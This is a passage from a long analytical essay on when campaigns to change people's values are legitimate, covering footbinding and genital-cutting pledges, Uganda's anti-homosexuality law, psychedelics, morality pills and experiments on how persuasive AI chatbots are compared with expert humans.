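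Missionaries founded the first pledge society against footbinding in 1874 for their converts, and Western women started a national one in 1895. Chinese reformers founded their own in 1897, which eventually had 300,000 members. According to survey figures Mackie cites, the share of girls with bound feet in Tinghsien, a conservative rural area south of Peking, fell from 99 per cent in 1889 to 94 per cent in 1899 and to zero in 1919. Outsiders introduced the pledge, but families could decline to join, and by 1908 Chinese women were running the Western women's society. The campaigners also told people that the custom was making China ridiculous abroad, which put harsher pressure on a country that foreign armies had repeatedly defeated.

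The pledges may deserve less credit than Mackie gives them. Laurel Bossen and Hill Gates, who drew on interviews with more than 1,800 elderly rural women for *Bound Feet, Young Hands* (2017), argue that binding kept girls sitting at spinning and other handwork, and that it ended as factory cloth made this work worthless. Mackie argues against theories of modernisation on the grounds that Chinese marriage customs changed later and more slowly than footbinding did, but this objection doesn't address an explanation based on the value of girls' handwork.

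### Villages in Senegal

In 1998 Mackie learned that villagers in Senegal had reinvented the pledge without reading his article. Women in Malicounda had announced in 1997 that they would stop cutting their daughters, after taking classes run by Tostan, an organisation that the American Molly Melching had founded in Senegal. The classes covered health, human rights, literacy and solving local problems. The announcement angered some neighbouring communities. Demba Diawara, an imam from another village, saw that families couldn't stop unless the villages they married into stopped too, so he went to talk to his relatives there. In 1998 thirteen villages jointly declared that they would stop.

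Nafissatou Diop and Ian Askew published the best-known evaluation of the programme in 2009. They compared 20 villages that had the classes with 20 that did not, interviewing women and men before and after. Approval of cutting fell further in the programme villages. Mothers there also reported that fewer of their daughters aged ten or under had been cut, while mothers in the comparison villages reported no such fall. But mothers may have underreported cutting, because Senegal had made it a crime in 1999 and women who had attended the classes knew which answer their teachers hoped for. Nobody had assigned the villages to the programme at random.

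A later evaluation for UNICEF (2008) found less cutting in villages years after their declarations than in comparison villages, though some families had continued the practice. It too relied on what people reported. Rigmor Berg and Eva Denison reviewed the research on prevention programmes in 2012 and found only eight controlled studies, all weak. The Tostan results are encouraging, but they can't show how much of the change came from the classes, the pledges or the law.

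Marriage may not be the main pressure in this region. Fieldwork in Senegal and Gambia suggests that cutting matters less for a woman's marriage prospects than for her standing among other women, who treat it as a sign that she respects her elders. If so, a promise about whom one's sons will marry is not aimed at the women whose opinion matters most.

### What researchers found in Sudan

If families are trapped as Mackie describes, we would expect nearly all families in a community to cut their daughters, or almost none. Efferson, Vogt and colleagues (2015), in *Female genital cutting is not a social coordination norm*, tested this in 45 communities in the Sudanese state of Gezira, using measures that didn't depend on asking parents. Families there usually have girls cut by the summer before they start school, and put henna on a young girl's feet only on that occasion. Photographers therefore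 took pictures of about 2,300 new pupils' feet, and doctors asked the girls during a routine examination whether they had been "purified".

One community had a cutting rate of 100 per cent. The others were spread between the extremes, with no gap between those that cut and those that didn't. Efferson and colleagues also gave 2,260 adults an implicit association test, which measures how readily people connect pictures of cut and uncut girls with good or bad words. The scores formed a single hump, whereas two rival norms should have produced two clusters. Families that cut seemed to be living alongside families that had stopped.

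These results are strong evidence against the simple trap in Gezira. They don't refute Bicchieri's broader account, because neighbours can put pressure on a family without refusing to let their children marry into it, and a single survey can't rule out that communities were in the middle of a slow change. The researchers also didn't evaluate any pledge, and Efferson told Dewedar that the study could not show one intervention to be better than another. But the results give a reason to distrust declarations as evidence of success. According to the University of Zurich, Vogt warned that a declaration may simply gather the families who were already inclined to stop.

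Much of the same team then tried to use this disagreement. In *Changing Cultural Attitudes on Female Genital Cutting*, Vogt, Zaid and colleagues (2016) made four versions of a 90-minute film about love and intrigue in a Sudanese family. In three of them, the relatives also spend about 27 minutes arguing over whether to cut their daughters. One of these three deals with values such as health, purity and religion, one with marriage prospects, and one with both. The fourth version, the control, leaves out the subject of cutting.

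In the first experiment, 189 people each watched a version chosen at random and took the association test immediately. Only 35.6 per cent of those who saw the control film associated uncut girls with good things more than bad, compared with between 66.7 and 72.9 per cent for each of the other three films. The second experiment covered 122 communities and 7,729 people, according to Nature Asia, and tested them about a week after the screening. By then only the film about both values and marriage had a detectable effect, which was about a sixth as large as the immediate effect. People who were most hostile to uncut girls at the start did not change.

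Neither experiment measured whether anyone stopped cutting, so they show only that a film can shift associations a little for a week. The films presented both sides, but in all three the grandfather, whom the family has been afraid to ask, finally agrees that they should stop.

### Five conditions for a legitimate campaign

Heng (2024), in *Moral change*, objects that philosophers tend to picture moral intervention as educated people handing down views that the public can only accept or resist. She would start from what people already want for their own lives. Five conditions might separate a campaign of that kind from an imposition:

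1. Somebody inside the community invited the campaigners or works with them as a partner.
2. The campaigners are open about who pays them and what they want.
3. What they tell people is accurate.
4. People can refuse without losing aid.
5. Those whom the practice harms get a hearing.

Requiring outsiders to be invited is a weaker test than it sounds. *National politics as international process* points out that foreign activists treated African governments' policies against cutting as an invitation to work there. But a government may adopt such a policy partly to please foreign donors, in which case the invitation is partly a result of outside influence. A strict rule would also give the people in charge a veto, since a seven-year-old can't ask for outside help herself. Partnership is still useful because local people know things that outsiders don't, as Diawara did. Ahmadu, Bader and colleagues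 (2025), in *Harms of the current global anti-FGM campaign*, describe a campaigner without such partners. In Copenhagen in 1980, African women boycotted a session at which the Western activist Fran Hosken spoke about "mutilation" (FGM, the campaigners' usual term, means female genital mutilation). Hosken's lack of partners didn't make cutting harmless, but it was good evidence that she would persuade few of the women who practised it.

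Openness matters most when the method is indirect. The Swiss National Committee of UNICEF funded the Sudanese film research, according to Informationsdienst Wissenschaft. A viewer who thinks she is watching an ordinary soap opera can't allow for this when the grandfather gives his blessing. Sudan's Saleema campaign raises a related worry. According to *The Saleema initiative in Sudan to abandon female genital mutilation* (2020), it aims to build positive associations with uncut girls through branding. Such advertising gives people no reason to change their minds, although defenders can say that it only offsets generations of insults directed at uncut girls.

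Accuracy is difficult because the word "cutting" covers very different procedures. Efferson and colleagues cite an estimate that, across six African countries, a single cohort of 15-year-old girls will lose nearly 130,000 years of life to complications of cutting in pregnancy and childbirth. A campaigner can honestly cite that figure, but she can't tell a woman whose daughter had a ritual prick that the girl faces the dangers of infibulation. The woman will probably notice that this isn't true and may then doubt everything else she hears.

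Donors can use aid to press for change openly, or the pressure can be built into a project. In 1996 the US Congress told American representatives at the World Bank and similar lenders to oppose most loans to countries where cutting was customary and the government ran no programme to educate people against it. The pressure is less obvious when development workers seek declarations against cutting alongside other local projects, as Efferson and colleagues note they usually do. A family that wants a new well finished then has a reason to declare something it doesn't believe. Donors can reduce this problem by promising that the well doesn't depend on the declaration. They can still refuse to fund cutting itself, which is different from making people's water depend on their opinions.

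The last condition applies to the community as well as to the campaigners. Husbands, elders and cutters can usually make themselves heard, but a girl who bled or a woman who can't give birth safely may not be able to. Campaigners must also listen to women who value what was done to them, even if listening doesn't change the campaigners' minds.

Accuracy and the freedom to refuse seem the closest to essential of the five, because without them people haven't had a fair chance to judge for themselves. All five concern changes in values, and being free to reject a campaign's message doesn't give people a right to continue the practice it opposes, as with the colonial ban on widow burning.

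### The same conditions in Uganda

A test of whether a campaign is legitimate is of little use if its supporters apply it only to campaigns they dislike. In March 2009 a Ugandan group, the Family Life Network, held a seminar in Kampala where three American speakers, including the evangelical pastor Scott Lively, presented homosexuality as a threat to children and families. Seven months later a member of parliament introduced a bill that would have punished some gay sex with death. A milder version became law in 2014, but a court annulled it that year because parliament had lacked a quorum. In 2023 parliament almost unanimously passed the Anti-Homosexuality Act, which provides for life imprisonment for gay sex, death for "aggravated homosexuality", and up to 20 years in prison for "promotion". The Constitutional Court upheld most of the act in 2024.

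The 2009 seminar easily meets the condition of invitation, because Ugandans organised it. Its aims were open, and nobody had to agree with Lively to receive aid. It fails on accuracy, because the speakers portrayed gay men as predators and Lively had co-written a book that blames homosexuals for Nazism, a claim historians reject. It also fails because the people its message would harm had no hearing. The act has made this much worse, since Ugandans who argue publicly for gay rights now risk prosecution. A foreign preacher who teaches his honest view of scripture and lets others answer him could meet all five conditions, even if his view is wrong.

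It is hard to tell how much the foreigners influenced the law. A Pew survey in 2007, two years before the seminar, had already found that more than nine in ten Ugandans thought society should reject homosexuality, and British colonial law had made gay sex a crime long before that. The website openDemocracy reported in 2020 that a group of American Christian organisations had spent at least $54 million in Africa since 2007, but this covered all their work there. Sharon Slater, who heads the American group Family Watch International, attended a conference of African legislators in Entebbe shortly after parliament first passed the 2023 bill, but her group denies supporting the law. When Ugandan activists sued Lively in the United States, a federal judge scathingly criticised his role but dismissed the case in 2017 for lack of jurisdiction.

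The evidence suggests that foreign preachers supplied arguments, contacts and encouragement that helped turn a common prejudice into a push for legislation. They didn't create the prejudice, and treating Ugandan pastors and politicians as puppets ignores what they said and did themselves.

Opponents of the law have also used pressure. The World Bank stopped approving new public loans to Uganda in August 2023 and resumed in 2025, while the law was still in force. As a way of changing Ugandans' values, this fails the condition about aid. The Bank could say that it was only refusing to finance discrimination. That would be a good defence for withholding money from a clinic that turned gay patients away, but a weaker one for delaying new roads and schools for people who had never voted on the act.

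### Gambia's attempt to repeal its ban

Campaigns can also provoke people into defending a practice more openly than before. About three-quarters of Gambian women aged 15 to 49 have undergone genital cutting. Yahya Jammeh, an autocrat who ruled for 22 years, had it banned in 2015, near the end of his rule. The first convictions came in August 2023, when three women were fined and a prominent imam took up their cause. In March 2024 Almameh Gibba, a member of parliament, introduced a bill to lift the ban, saying that it violated religious and cultural rights. The assembly, in which only five of the 58 members were women, voted 42 to 4 to send the bill to a committee.

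The committee heard from doctors, religious leaders and women who had undergone cutting, and recommended keeping the ban. In July 2024 the assembly voted the bill down. Gibba and several religious leaders then challenged the ban in the Supreme Court as unconstitutional. The court was hearing the case in early 2026, and the ban was still in force.

Supporters of the repeal bill described the ban as a foreign imposition, and its origin under Jammeh made that claim easier to make. The timing suggests that the prosecutions set off the repeal attempt, since the law had caused little trouble while nobody enforced it. But Gambian women led the defence of the ban, many of them from personal experience, so the dispute was at least as much among Gambians as against outsiders. The attempt also gave the ban a public debate in an elected parliament that its opponents might have won, which it had lacked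 in 2015.

### The dispute over harms of the campaign

The campaign against genital cutting also drew a backlash from scholars. In a September 2025 essay in the *Journal of Medical Ethics*, Ahmadu and 25 co-authors argue that the campaign does harm, especially to immigrants in rich countries, though they disagree about whether any genital cutting of children is acceptable. They say most migrants who expect to stay give up the practice, yet governments often count every daughter of a family from a practising country as at risk. Doctors question women about their genitals during visits for other reasons, and some women then avoid doctors. In an Australian case, two girls went through medical examinations over six years before both sides accepted that there was no evidence of injury.

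Ahmadu and colleagues also complain of a double standard. Western clinics trim the labia of girls under 18 for cosmetic reasons, and few countries restrict the circumcision of boys, while the law punishes even a ritual prick on an African girl. They want people to use the word "mutilation" only for their own bodies.

Critics saw the essay as an attack on protections for girls. In *Are anti-FGM campaigns harmful*, the campaigner Burrage (2026) says that opposing cutting is a basic duty of human rights and medicine, and that the practice is a leading cause of girls' deaths where it is common. AWRA Group's *Violence against girls is not a thought experiment* grants that racial profiling and heavy-handed safeguarding are real problems that survivors have raised for decades, but objects that such debates often go on without those survivors. The Kenyan publication The Elephant describes a wider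 split between people who want zero tolerance and people who fear that heavy policing drives cutting underground.

The essay is most convincing on how European and Australian officials treat families who have mostly stopped cutting. Governments could fix the faults it describes by requiring better evidence before they examine a child or take a passport, and they could do this without tolerating cutting. The essay is less convincing on health. It says that serious long-term complications are the exception, but its list of facts comes from a 2012 statement that some of the same scholars helped to write. It also concedes that much of the research is poor, and poor research doesn't show that a procedure is safe. The charge of a double standard is fair, but it could equally be a reason to protect boys and the daughters of rich Westerners better.

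## Psychedelics and changes of value that bypass reasons

Viewers of the Sudanese films heard a family argue about cutting, so they had reasons to weigh even if the plot favoured one side. Psychedelic drugs, such as psilocybin (from "magic" mushrooms), LSD and the Amazonian brew ayahuasca, may change what people care about without any argument. Suppose that Ruth, an ambitious lawyer, volunteers for a psilocybin trial after reading everything the researchers give her. She spends an afternoon feeling that she is one with all living things. A month later she cares less about promotion and more about her neighbours, and she can't name any reason that persuaded her.

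Whether Ruth's change of values meets the process criterion depends on what the criterion requires. Nobody forced or deceived her, and she knew she was taking a drug. But she underwent a non-rational transformation, a change of values caused by something other than reasons. Her change is legitimate if a free choice at the start is enough, but not if people must reach each new value by weighing reasons.

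### Consenting to something one cannot imagine

In *Transformative Experience* (2014), L. A. Paul argues that people can't evaluate some experiences in advance. An experience is epistemically transformative if a person can learn what it is like only by having it, and personally transformative if it changes her core preferences. Paul's example is an offer to become a vampire. Your friends have all accepted and say they love it, but they are vampires now, and you can't imagine what they mean.

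This creates two problems for someone who wants to choose rationally. She can't compare the options by how good each would be for her, because she doesn't know what one of them is like. Even if she did, she would have to decide whether to judge it by her present preferences or by those she would acquire. Ruth might regard losing her ambition as a disaster before the experience and be glad of it afterwards.

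One reply is that Ruth can rely on statistics, as patients do when they choose an operation they have never had. If most volunteers are glad they took part, she probably will be too. Paul thinks choosing this way leaves out the person's own view of what her life should be like. The statistics also come from people whose standards may have changed, as the vampires' did. Paul suggests that a person can instead ask whether she wants to discover what the experience and the preferences it brings would be like.

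People can still meaningfully consent to psychedelics under this argument, just as they freely choose parenthood without knowing beforehand what it is like. But the argument does change what researchers should tell volunteers. Nayak, White and colleagues (2024) point out in *Psychedelic Experiences Increase Mind Perception but do not Change Atheist-Believer Status* that some patients could regard a new worldview as a harm, and that it could strain their relationships. They say that adequate consent requires telling people this may happen. The warning has to come before the dose because volunteers can't stop the drug's effects at will once they have swallowed it.

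### Beliefs about the world

Researchers have measured beliefs about the nature of reality more often than moral values. In *Psychedelics alter metaphysical beliefs*, Timmermann, Kettner and colleagues (2021) asked people planning to attend a psychedelic ceremony about such beliefs, including whether everything in the universe has a mind and whether there is a separate realm beyond the physical one. 866 people answered, but the before-and-after comparisons cover only 122. These people moved away from the view that only physical things exist, by about a third of a standard deviation after four weeks and nearly half after six months. First-time users moved further. The study had no comparison group, so the ceremonies, the other people there or the users' expectations could have caused the change, rather than the drug.

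Timmermann and colleagues also used data from a trial in which 30 depressed patients received psilocybin and 29 received escitalopram, a common antidepressant. After six weeks the psilocybin group had shifted in the same direction. The difference between the groups was statistically significant only on a one-sided test, which tests only for a difference in the predicted direction. Many patients could probably tell which drug they had taken, so expectations may have affected the results here too.

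Retrospective surveys show much larger changes. Nayak and Griffiths (2022), in *A Single Belief-Changing Psychedelic Experience Is Associated With Increased Attribution of Consciousness*, report answers from 1,606 people about an experience that had happened eight years earlier on average. The share who thought plants could have conscious experience rose from 26 per cent before it to 61 per cent after, and the share who thought insects could rose from 33 to 57 per cent. Belief in free will did not change. In results from the same survey, the share calling themselves non-believers fell from 36 to 13 per cent. But the researchers had advertised for people whose beliefs had changed, so they were almost certain to find changes.

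Nayak and colleagues then ran a better test. They recruited people who already planned to take psilocybin, did not mention beliefs in the advertisement, and questioned participants before the experience and two to three months after it. Among the 657 who answered both times, the share of non-believers went from 24.4 to 25.4 per cent and the share of believers from 46.1 to 46.6 per cent. Views on whether reality is physical, mental or both hardly changed, but people became somewhat more willing to attribute consciousness to animals, plants and fungi. This study had no control group either, most participants had used psychedelics before, and most of the roughly 8,000 people who answered the first questionnaire dropped out. Still, it suggests that the earlier surveys overstated how often people convert.

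These beliefs are not moral values, and someone can decide that the universe is conscious and go on treating her staff badly. But they may affect morality indirectly. For example, a person who comes to think that ants can feel has a new reason not to poison them. If ants can't feel, her new concern is kind but rests on a mistake.

### Moral and political values

There is less evidence on values themselves. In *Effects of psilocybin on personality, psychiatric symptoms, and values* (2026), Kerr-Gaffney, Myrtle and colleagues analysed a trial in which 89 healthy volunteers received 25 milligrams of psilocybin, 10 milligrams or a placebo. After 12 weeks, volunteers rated how far their concern for others had changed, on a scale from −2 (strongly decreased) to +2 (strongly increased). The average rating was 0.66 for the higher dose, 0.53 for the lower dose and 0.15 for the placebo.

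This is the best evidence that psilocybin can change something recognisably moral, but it comes from people's own reports of having changed. The researchers did not measure these values beforehand, and volunteers who hallucinated knew they had not taken the placebo. The volunteers did complete a standard personality questionnaire before and after, and it showed no difference between the groups, even on agreeableness. By week 12, concern about social and planetary issues was no higher than with placebo. It would be more informative to ask Ruth's neighbours whether she had become more helpful than to ask Ruth herself.

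The best-known claim that psychedelics change political views comes from a very small study. In *Increased nature relatedness and decreased authoritarian political views after psilocybin*, Lyons and Carhart-Harris (2018) compared seven patients with severe depression, who all knew they were getting psilocybin, with seven healthy people who got nothing. The patients' average score for authoritarian views fell from 2.89 to 2.43 after a week. Seven to twelve months later it was 2.27, but only six patients remained in the comparison, and the fall was no longer statistically significant. The two groups did not differ significantly at any point. The healthy group started at 2.40, so the patients may have moved closer to healthy people's views as their depression lifted.

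In 2020 the psychologists Matthew Johnson and David Yaden wrote in *Scientific American* that there was no good evidence that psychedelics change people's politics or religion. The evidence for a change in politics looks no stronger now. Brian Pace and Neşe Devenot (2021) describe psychedelic enthusiasts on the far right, and they think the drugs can strengthen very different political outlooks depending on the user and the people around them. If so, handing out psilocybin would probably not reduce authoritarianism.

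### Clergy, and the people who paid

Griffiths, Jesse and colleagues (2025) gave psilocybin to religious leaders who had never taken a psychedelic (*Effects of Psilocybin on Religious and Spiritual Attitudes and Behaviors in Clergy*). Six months after screening, 13 who had already had their sessions reported more improvement in their religious practices, their attitudes to their religion and their effectiveness as leaders than 16 who were still waiting. Twenty-four people eventually completed both sessions. Sixteen months later, 96 per cent of them ranked at least one session among the five most spiritually significant experiences of their lives, and 79 per cent strongly agreed that it had improved practices such as prayer. These later results have no comparison group, because by then everyone had taken the drug.

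An audit by Johns Hopkins, one of the two universities involved, found serious faults. Two people had worked directly on the study without approval from the university's ethics board, and one of them was also funding it. Another funder had led the analysis of what participants said, and nobody had told the board about that person's financial role. One source of funding was the successor to a council dedicated to "making direct experience of the sacred more available to more people". The council's convenor, Robert Jesse, helped design the study.

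According to Nautilus' *Clergy Blown Away by Psilocybin*, the recruitment advertisements may also have led participants to expect something sacred, and many of them had been thinking of leaving their profession. Religion News Service reported that several later became leaders in psychedelic spirituality. Joe Welker, a former divinity student who had worked for a Christian psychedelic group, accused the researchers of manipulating clergy into supporting a pro-psychedelic agenda, according to DoubleBlind's *Church Expels Reverend After Psychedelic Study*.

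The audit doesn't show that the clergy were manipulated or that they regret taking part. But a campaigner should be open about who funds the campaign and what the funders want, and this applies even more to people who are about to make someone unusually impressionable. A rabbi who knew that a funder hoped she would encounter the sacred could allow for that when interpreting her experience. If she didn't know, she was less well informed than she seemed, even if she had read all about dosage and side effects.

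### Insight and suggestion

The strongest defence of Ruth's change is that she may have learned something. Chris Letheby, an Australian philosopher who co-wrote the 2021 survey of ceremony-goers, argues in *Philosophy of Psychedelics* (2021) that people can gain real insight from these drugs even if no cosmic mind exists. He thinks the drugs loosen the brain's usual model of the self. A person can then discover that her habitual way of seeing herself is only one possibility, and may notice feelings or patterns in her life that she had been avoiding.

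Suppose Ruth realised during the session that she hasn't listened to her sister for years. No argument led her to this thought, but she can check it the next day by asking her sister. If it's true, it gives her a reason to change, and where the thought came from no longer matters much. Chemists don't reject a formula because it came to somebody in a dream. The drug may also help people act on reasons they already accept, as when a smoker who has wanted to stop for years finally does. On this account the experience bypasses reasons only at first. Therapists usually hold "integration" sessions afterwards, where patients talk through what happened and decide what to make of it.

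The first objection to trusting such changes is that people on psychedelics are suggestible. In Timmermann and colleagues' survey, people whose beliefs changed more had tended to feel emotionally in step with the others at the ceremony, and the strength of this link depended on how readily they conformed to their peers. Nobody recorded what the organisers or the other participants believed, so some of the "insights" may have been other people's opinions. Charles Manson gave LSD to his followers in the late 1960s while he was teaching them his own doctrines. A careful therapist is nothing like Manson, but she also has views, which could influence a patient who is in no state to argue with them.

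A second difficulty is that a false insight can feel like a true one. *Psychedelics and Consciousness* describes a "noetic" sense, in which what people perceive on the drug often seems more real than ordinary life. The feeling of insight misleads sober people too. Ruben Laukkonen and colleagues (2020) showed volunteers claims that each contained a scrambled word. When people unscrambled the word and felt an "aha", they rated the claim as more likely to be true, although solving the anagram was no evidence for it.

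Integration could correct these errors or entrench them. If Ruth's therapist asks what she makes of the experience, tells her it may mean nothing, and encourages her to talk to friends who have never taken the drug, she has a fair chance to reject it. If the therapist treats every doubt as "resistance", he resembles the recruiter for Elsa's cult.

So the most defensible test is whether Ruth can check what she took from the session by means that don't depend on the drug or the people who gave it to her. Her belief about her sister passes easily, while a conviction that the universe loves her fails, though she may still hold it on faith. Her greater concern for her neighbours falls between the two, because she can't verify it like a fact, but she can ask, when sober, whether their interests deserve more of her time, and she can hear from colleagues who think she is neglecting her clients.

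### A morality pill

Psilocybin's effects are too uncertain to show what would be wrong with a drug that reliably improved people, so philosophers have imagined one. Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu (2008) argue that human moral psychology evolved in small groups and is dangerously inadequate now that a few people could kill millions. They conclude that researchers should look for biological ways to make people more moral. They also argue that safe ones should perhaps be obligatory, like education or fluoride in the water, because the people who most need them would be the least inclined to take them.

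Parker Crutchfield (2019) goes further and argues that if such treatment should be compulsory, it should also be covert. He regards it as a public health measure, and he thinks a secret programme would interfere less with people's liberty and autonomy than an open one that they might resent or resist. Alexander Zambrano doubts that this is a matter of public health, and replies that secrecy doesn't respect autonomy better than openness does. Zambrano's position is much stronger, because an interference can fail to respect people's autonomy even if they don't know about it and so feel no frustration, as when the police secretly read their letters.

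Suppose two women take the same pill, and both become more sympathetic to strangers and are pleased with the change. Ines chose to take it after reading the evidence, while Olga's government secretly put it in her coffee. Ines not only consented but also knows why she has changed. When a beggar's story moves her to tears, she can ask whether the story is convincing or the pill is making her soft. Olga, who doesn't know about the pill, will assume that she is seeing the beggar's need more clearly. The secrecy denied Olga a choice and also made her less able to reflect on her new sympathy.

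It also matters how the pill works. Thomas Douglas has defended the voluntary use of drugs to weaken emotions, such as racial aversion, that interfere with moral thinking. In a 2012 experiment by Sylvia Terbeck and colleagues with 36 white volunteers, a single dose of propranolol, a heart drug, reduced unconscious racial bias but not openly expressed prejudice, which is weak evidence that such drugs are possible. A drug of this kind could leave people better able to respond to reasons, whereas a pill that implanted the belief that eating meat is wrong would give them no argument for it, even if the belief were true.

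The hardest version is a pill that Ines takes willingly and that makes her permanently unable to doubt her new values. Because she consented, she has no complaint against the person who sold it to her. But each of her later values would depend on a decision she could never reconsider, even if she learned that the pill had made her kind to people who were exploiting her.

The British philosopher John Harris objects that moral improvement by drugs threatens the "freedom to fall", the freedom to do wrong, without which doing right would deserve no credit. This objection is persuasive against pills that make wrongdoing impossible, but much less so against Douglas's, since a man with less racial aversion can still choose to discriminate. Harris also stresses that being moral requires working out what to do, not just having stronger feelings. Molly Crockett and colleagues (2010) found that citalopram,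 a common antidepressant, made volunteers less willing to approve of killing one person to save several. Philosophers have argued for decades over whether that is an improvement, so a government would have to decide the question for everyone before adding a morality drug to the water.

### The peace button

Ammann admits that refusing to press the button that would make everyone peaceful has a drawback, because people who follow her standard will sometimes miss good changes. She accepts this because she thinks giving up the standard would risk much worse.

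The button is appealing partly because "peaceful" is undefined. If someone had pressed it in America in 1860, it might have prevented the Civil War but left slavery in place, and the slaves would have lost the will to revolt. To test the process alone, we have to stipulate that the button also makes people just.

A second button could jam every weapon on earth instead. The argument from rescue supports pressing it, because it stops people from killing without changing their opinions. An officer who is still eager for war has no right to a working missile. If both buttons existed, there would be little excuse for pressing the first, since it changes the values of billions of people who were never going to attack anyone.

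If only the first button existed and a nuclear war were certain without it, refusing to press it would be hard to defend. People would die so that others could keep values they had no right to act on. The change can still be illegitimate by Ammann's standard, which concerns only how the change came about, but an illegitimate change can be the least bad option. The standard rightly excludes pressing the button because the world would be somewhat nicer. Everyone would approve afterwards, including the person who pressed it, and nobody with the old values would be left to point out a mistake. In practice no one would have the certainty the example assumes, which is a strong reason to treat Ammann's refusal as the rule.

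### Grief, conversion and falling in love

Ordinary life also changes people's values without argument. A man whose wife dies may stop caring about money. A woman who falls in love may move to another country and take up her partner's causes. Some religious converts report that their whole outlook changed in an afternoon. If such changes are legitimate, new values don't always have to come from deliberation.

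These changes can still be partly based on reasons, though. The widower's grief responds to a real loss, and it may show him what he had neglected. Love usually responds to qualities in the other person. Psilocybin has effects whether or not anything has happened that deserves a response, so later checking matters more for the user than for the widower.

Religious conversion is the closest comparison to a change of values on psychedelics. Griffiths, Hurwitz and colleagues (2019), in *Survey of subjective "God encounter experiences"*, questioned 809 people who reported meeting God, or something like God, without a drug, and nearly 3,500 who reported it after taking one. Across the groups, more than two-thirds of those who had been atheists beforehand said they no longer were. Like other retrospective surveys, this one can't show how often such experiences convert people. But anyone who accepts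 a sudden conversion during prayer can't reject one on psilocybin merely because it was sudden. The psychologist William James, who studied both conversion and drugs, wanted to judge religious experiences by their fruits, "not by their roots". That is the outcome criterion, and it seems too permissive, since a convert can become charitable because a preacher lied to her.

Nobody consents to grief, so consent can't be necessary for every acceptable change of values. Consent matters when somebody else brings the change about, which is why Olga has been wronged, even if she is happier, and the widower has not. Reversibility can't be essential either, because the widower can't go back to being a man who has never lost anyone. But being able to undo a mistake matters more the less a person can know in advance, so researchers have good reason to start volunteers on a low dose.

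Later reflection has the widest role, because it applies whether or not anyone caused the change. The widower, the convert and Ruth can all ask whether their new values survive sober thought and other people's criticism. But reflection can't cancel a wrong that someone did to them, and it works badly when they don't know what changed them. In *A Midsummer Night's Dream*, the fairy king Oberon puts a potion on the sleeping Demetrius's eyes to make him love Helena. Oberon uses an antidote on his own wife but leaves Demetrius enchanted, and Demetrius happily marries Helena. He may be right to stay with her, especially as he had courted her before the play began, but he can't properly decide that until somebody tells him about the potion.

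## What is known about AI systems changing people's views

Unlike a drug, a chatbot changes people's minds with words, so the people it persuades can at least examine what it said. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on large language models, which are programs that learn to produce replies by training on enormous amounts of text. Hundreds of millions of people talk to them every week, and researchers have tested how much these conversations can change opinions. Most of the large experiments measure what people think of a policy just after a conversation, which is not the same as measuring their values.

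### Chatbots against expert persuaders

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, report four preregistered experiments that compared chatbots with human persuaders in 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. The UK government's AI Security Institute supported the work, and several of the researchers are based there.

In the first three experiments, people rated their agreement with one of ten British policy proposals on a scale from 0 to 100. They then chatted by text, typically for about 14 minutes, with a partner who tried to persuade them, and rated the proposal again. Nobody told them whether the partner was human. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic. The persuasive effect is how much further the other participants' ratings moved than the control group's.

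Some of the human persuaders were ordinary members of the public. Others were the top performers among 1,154 people in a four-round persuasion tournament. The elite debaters had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four had been world champions. They helped choose the ten proposals, spent about eight paid hours researching them, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The professional canvassers came from a fundraising firm, and a typical canvasser had held about 10,000 such conversations at work. The table gives each group's effect and the AI's lead over it, in percentage points.

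| Persuaders | Number | Effect | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top tournament performers | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

For the coaching, debaters returned to practise against the AI that had beaten them. They could reread their old conversations and see what the AI would have written in their place. Afterwards they wrote longer messages and made more factual claims, but their effect rose by only 1.0 point, which could easily be chance. (The lead of 4.1 points comes from a comparison within the coached debaters' own experiment. Measured in the same way, the AI had led them by 6.0 points before coaching.)

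In the main analysis, none of the 275 human persuaders in the first two experiments matched the AI. Among people who initially opposed a proposal, 48 per cent supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to a human, depending on the group of persuaders.

The fourth experiment measured donations instead of opinions. After a conversation about the charity Save the Children, 2,888 people could give it any part of a £1 bonus. Canvassers from a firm that had raised over £800,000 for the charity increased the average gift by 6.6 pence compared with the control group. The chatbot, Claude Opus 4.6, increased it by 21.3 pence. This shows that a chatbot can affect what people do as well as what they tell researchers, though giving away part of an unexpected £1 is a small sacrifice.

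### Why more claims persuade

The debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half to write. The AI's averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once. In the second experiment, the researchers therefore limited some of the AI systems to roughly the debaters' length and speed. These systems' lead over the coached debaters disappeared, with an estimated difference of 0.0 points and a margin of about 1.7 points either way.

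Hackenburg and colleagues infer that the AI's advantage comes from how much text it can produce in a given time. More text leaves room for more factual claims, and the limits cut the AI's claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. People then rated its arguments as weaker and said they had learned less. Their ratings of how much they enjoyed the conversation and how well the partner understood them also fell, but only about half as much. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in persuasive effect. After adjusting for the number of claims, the researchers found no clear difference in persuasive effect between humans and AI.

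The evidence about speed and length is stronger than the evidence about claims, because the researchers randomly assigned limits on speed and length but only counted the claims. Long replies may have advantages other than containing more claims. It is also unclear why more claims would persuade people. Each claim might add a little, or a long list might be more likely to include the one point that matters to a particular listener. People might also treat a long list as a sign of a strong case and hardly weigh the claims themselves. The chat software also put the humans at some disadvantage, since they couldn't paste in prepared text or type while they waited for a reply.

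Earlier work by much of the same team is consistent with these findings. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, tested 76,977 British adults on 707 political issues. Models told to concentrate on facts and evidence moved people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 points for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Models told to connect a policy with the listener's moral values were less persuasive than models given only that basic instruction. Giving the models personal information added less than half a point on average, although many people fear that chatbots will tailor their arguments to each person.

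Extra training mattered more. In one method, a second model predicted which of at least twelve possible replies would shift the listener's opinion most, and the chatbot sent that reply. This raised the effect of a small, freely available model from about 6 points to about 9, matching a much larger commercial model. A group that wants a persuasive chatbot may therefore not need the most advanced model.

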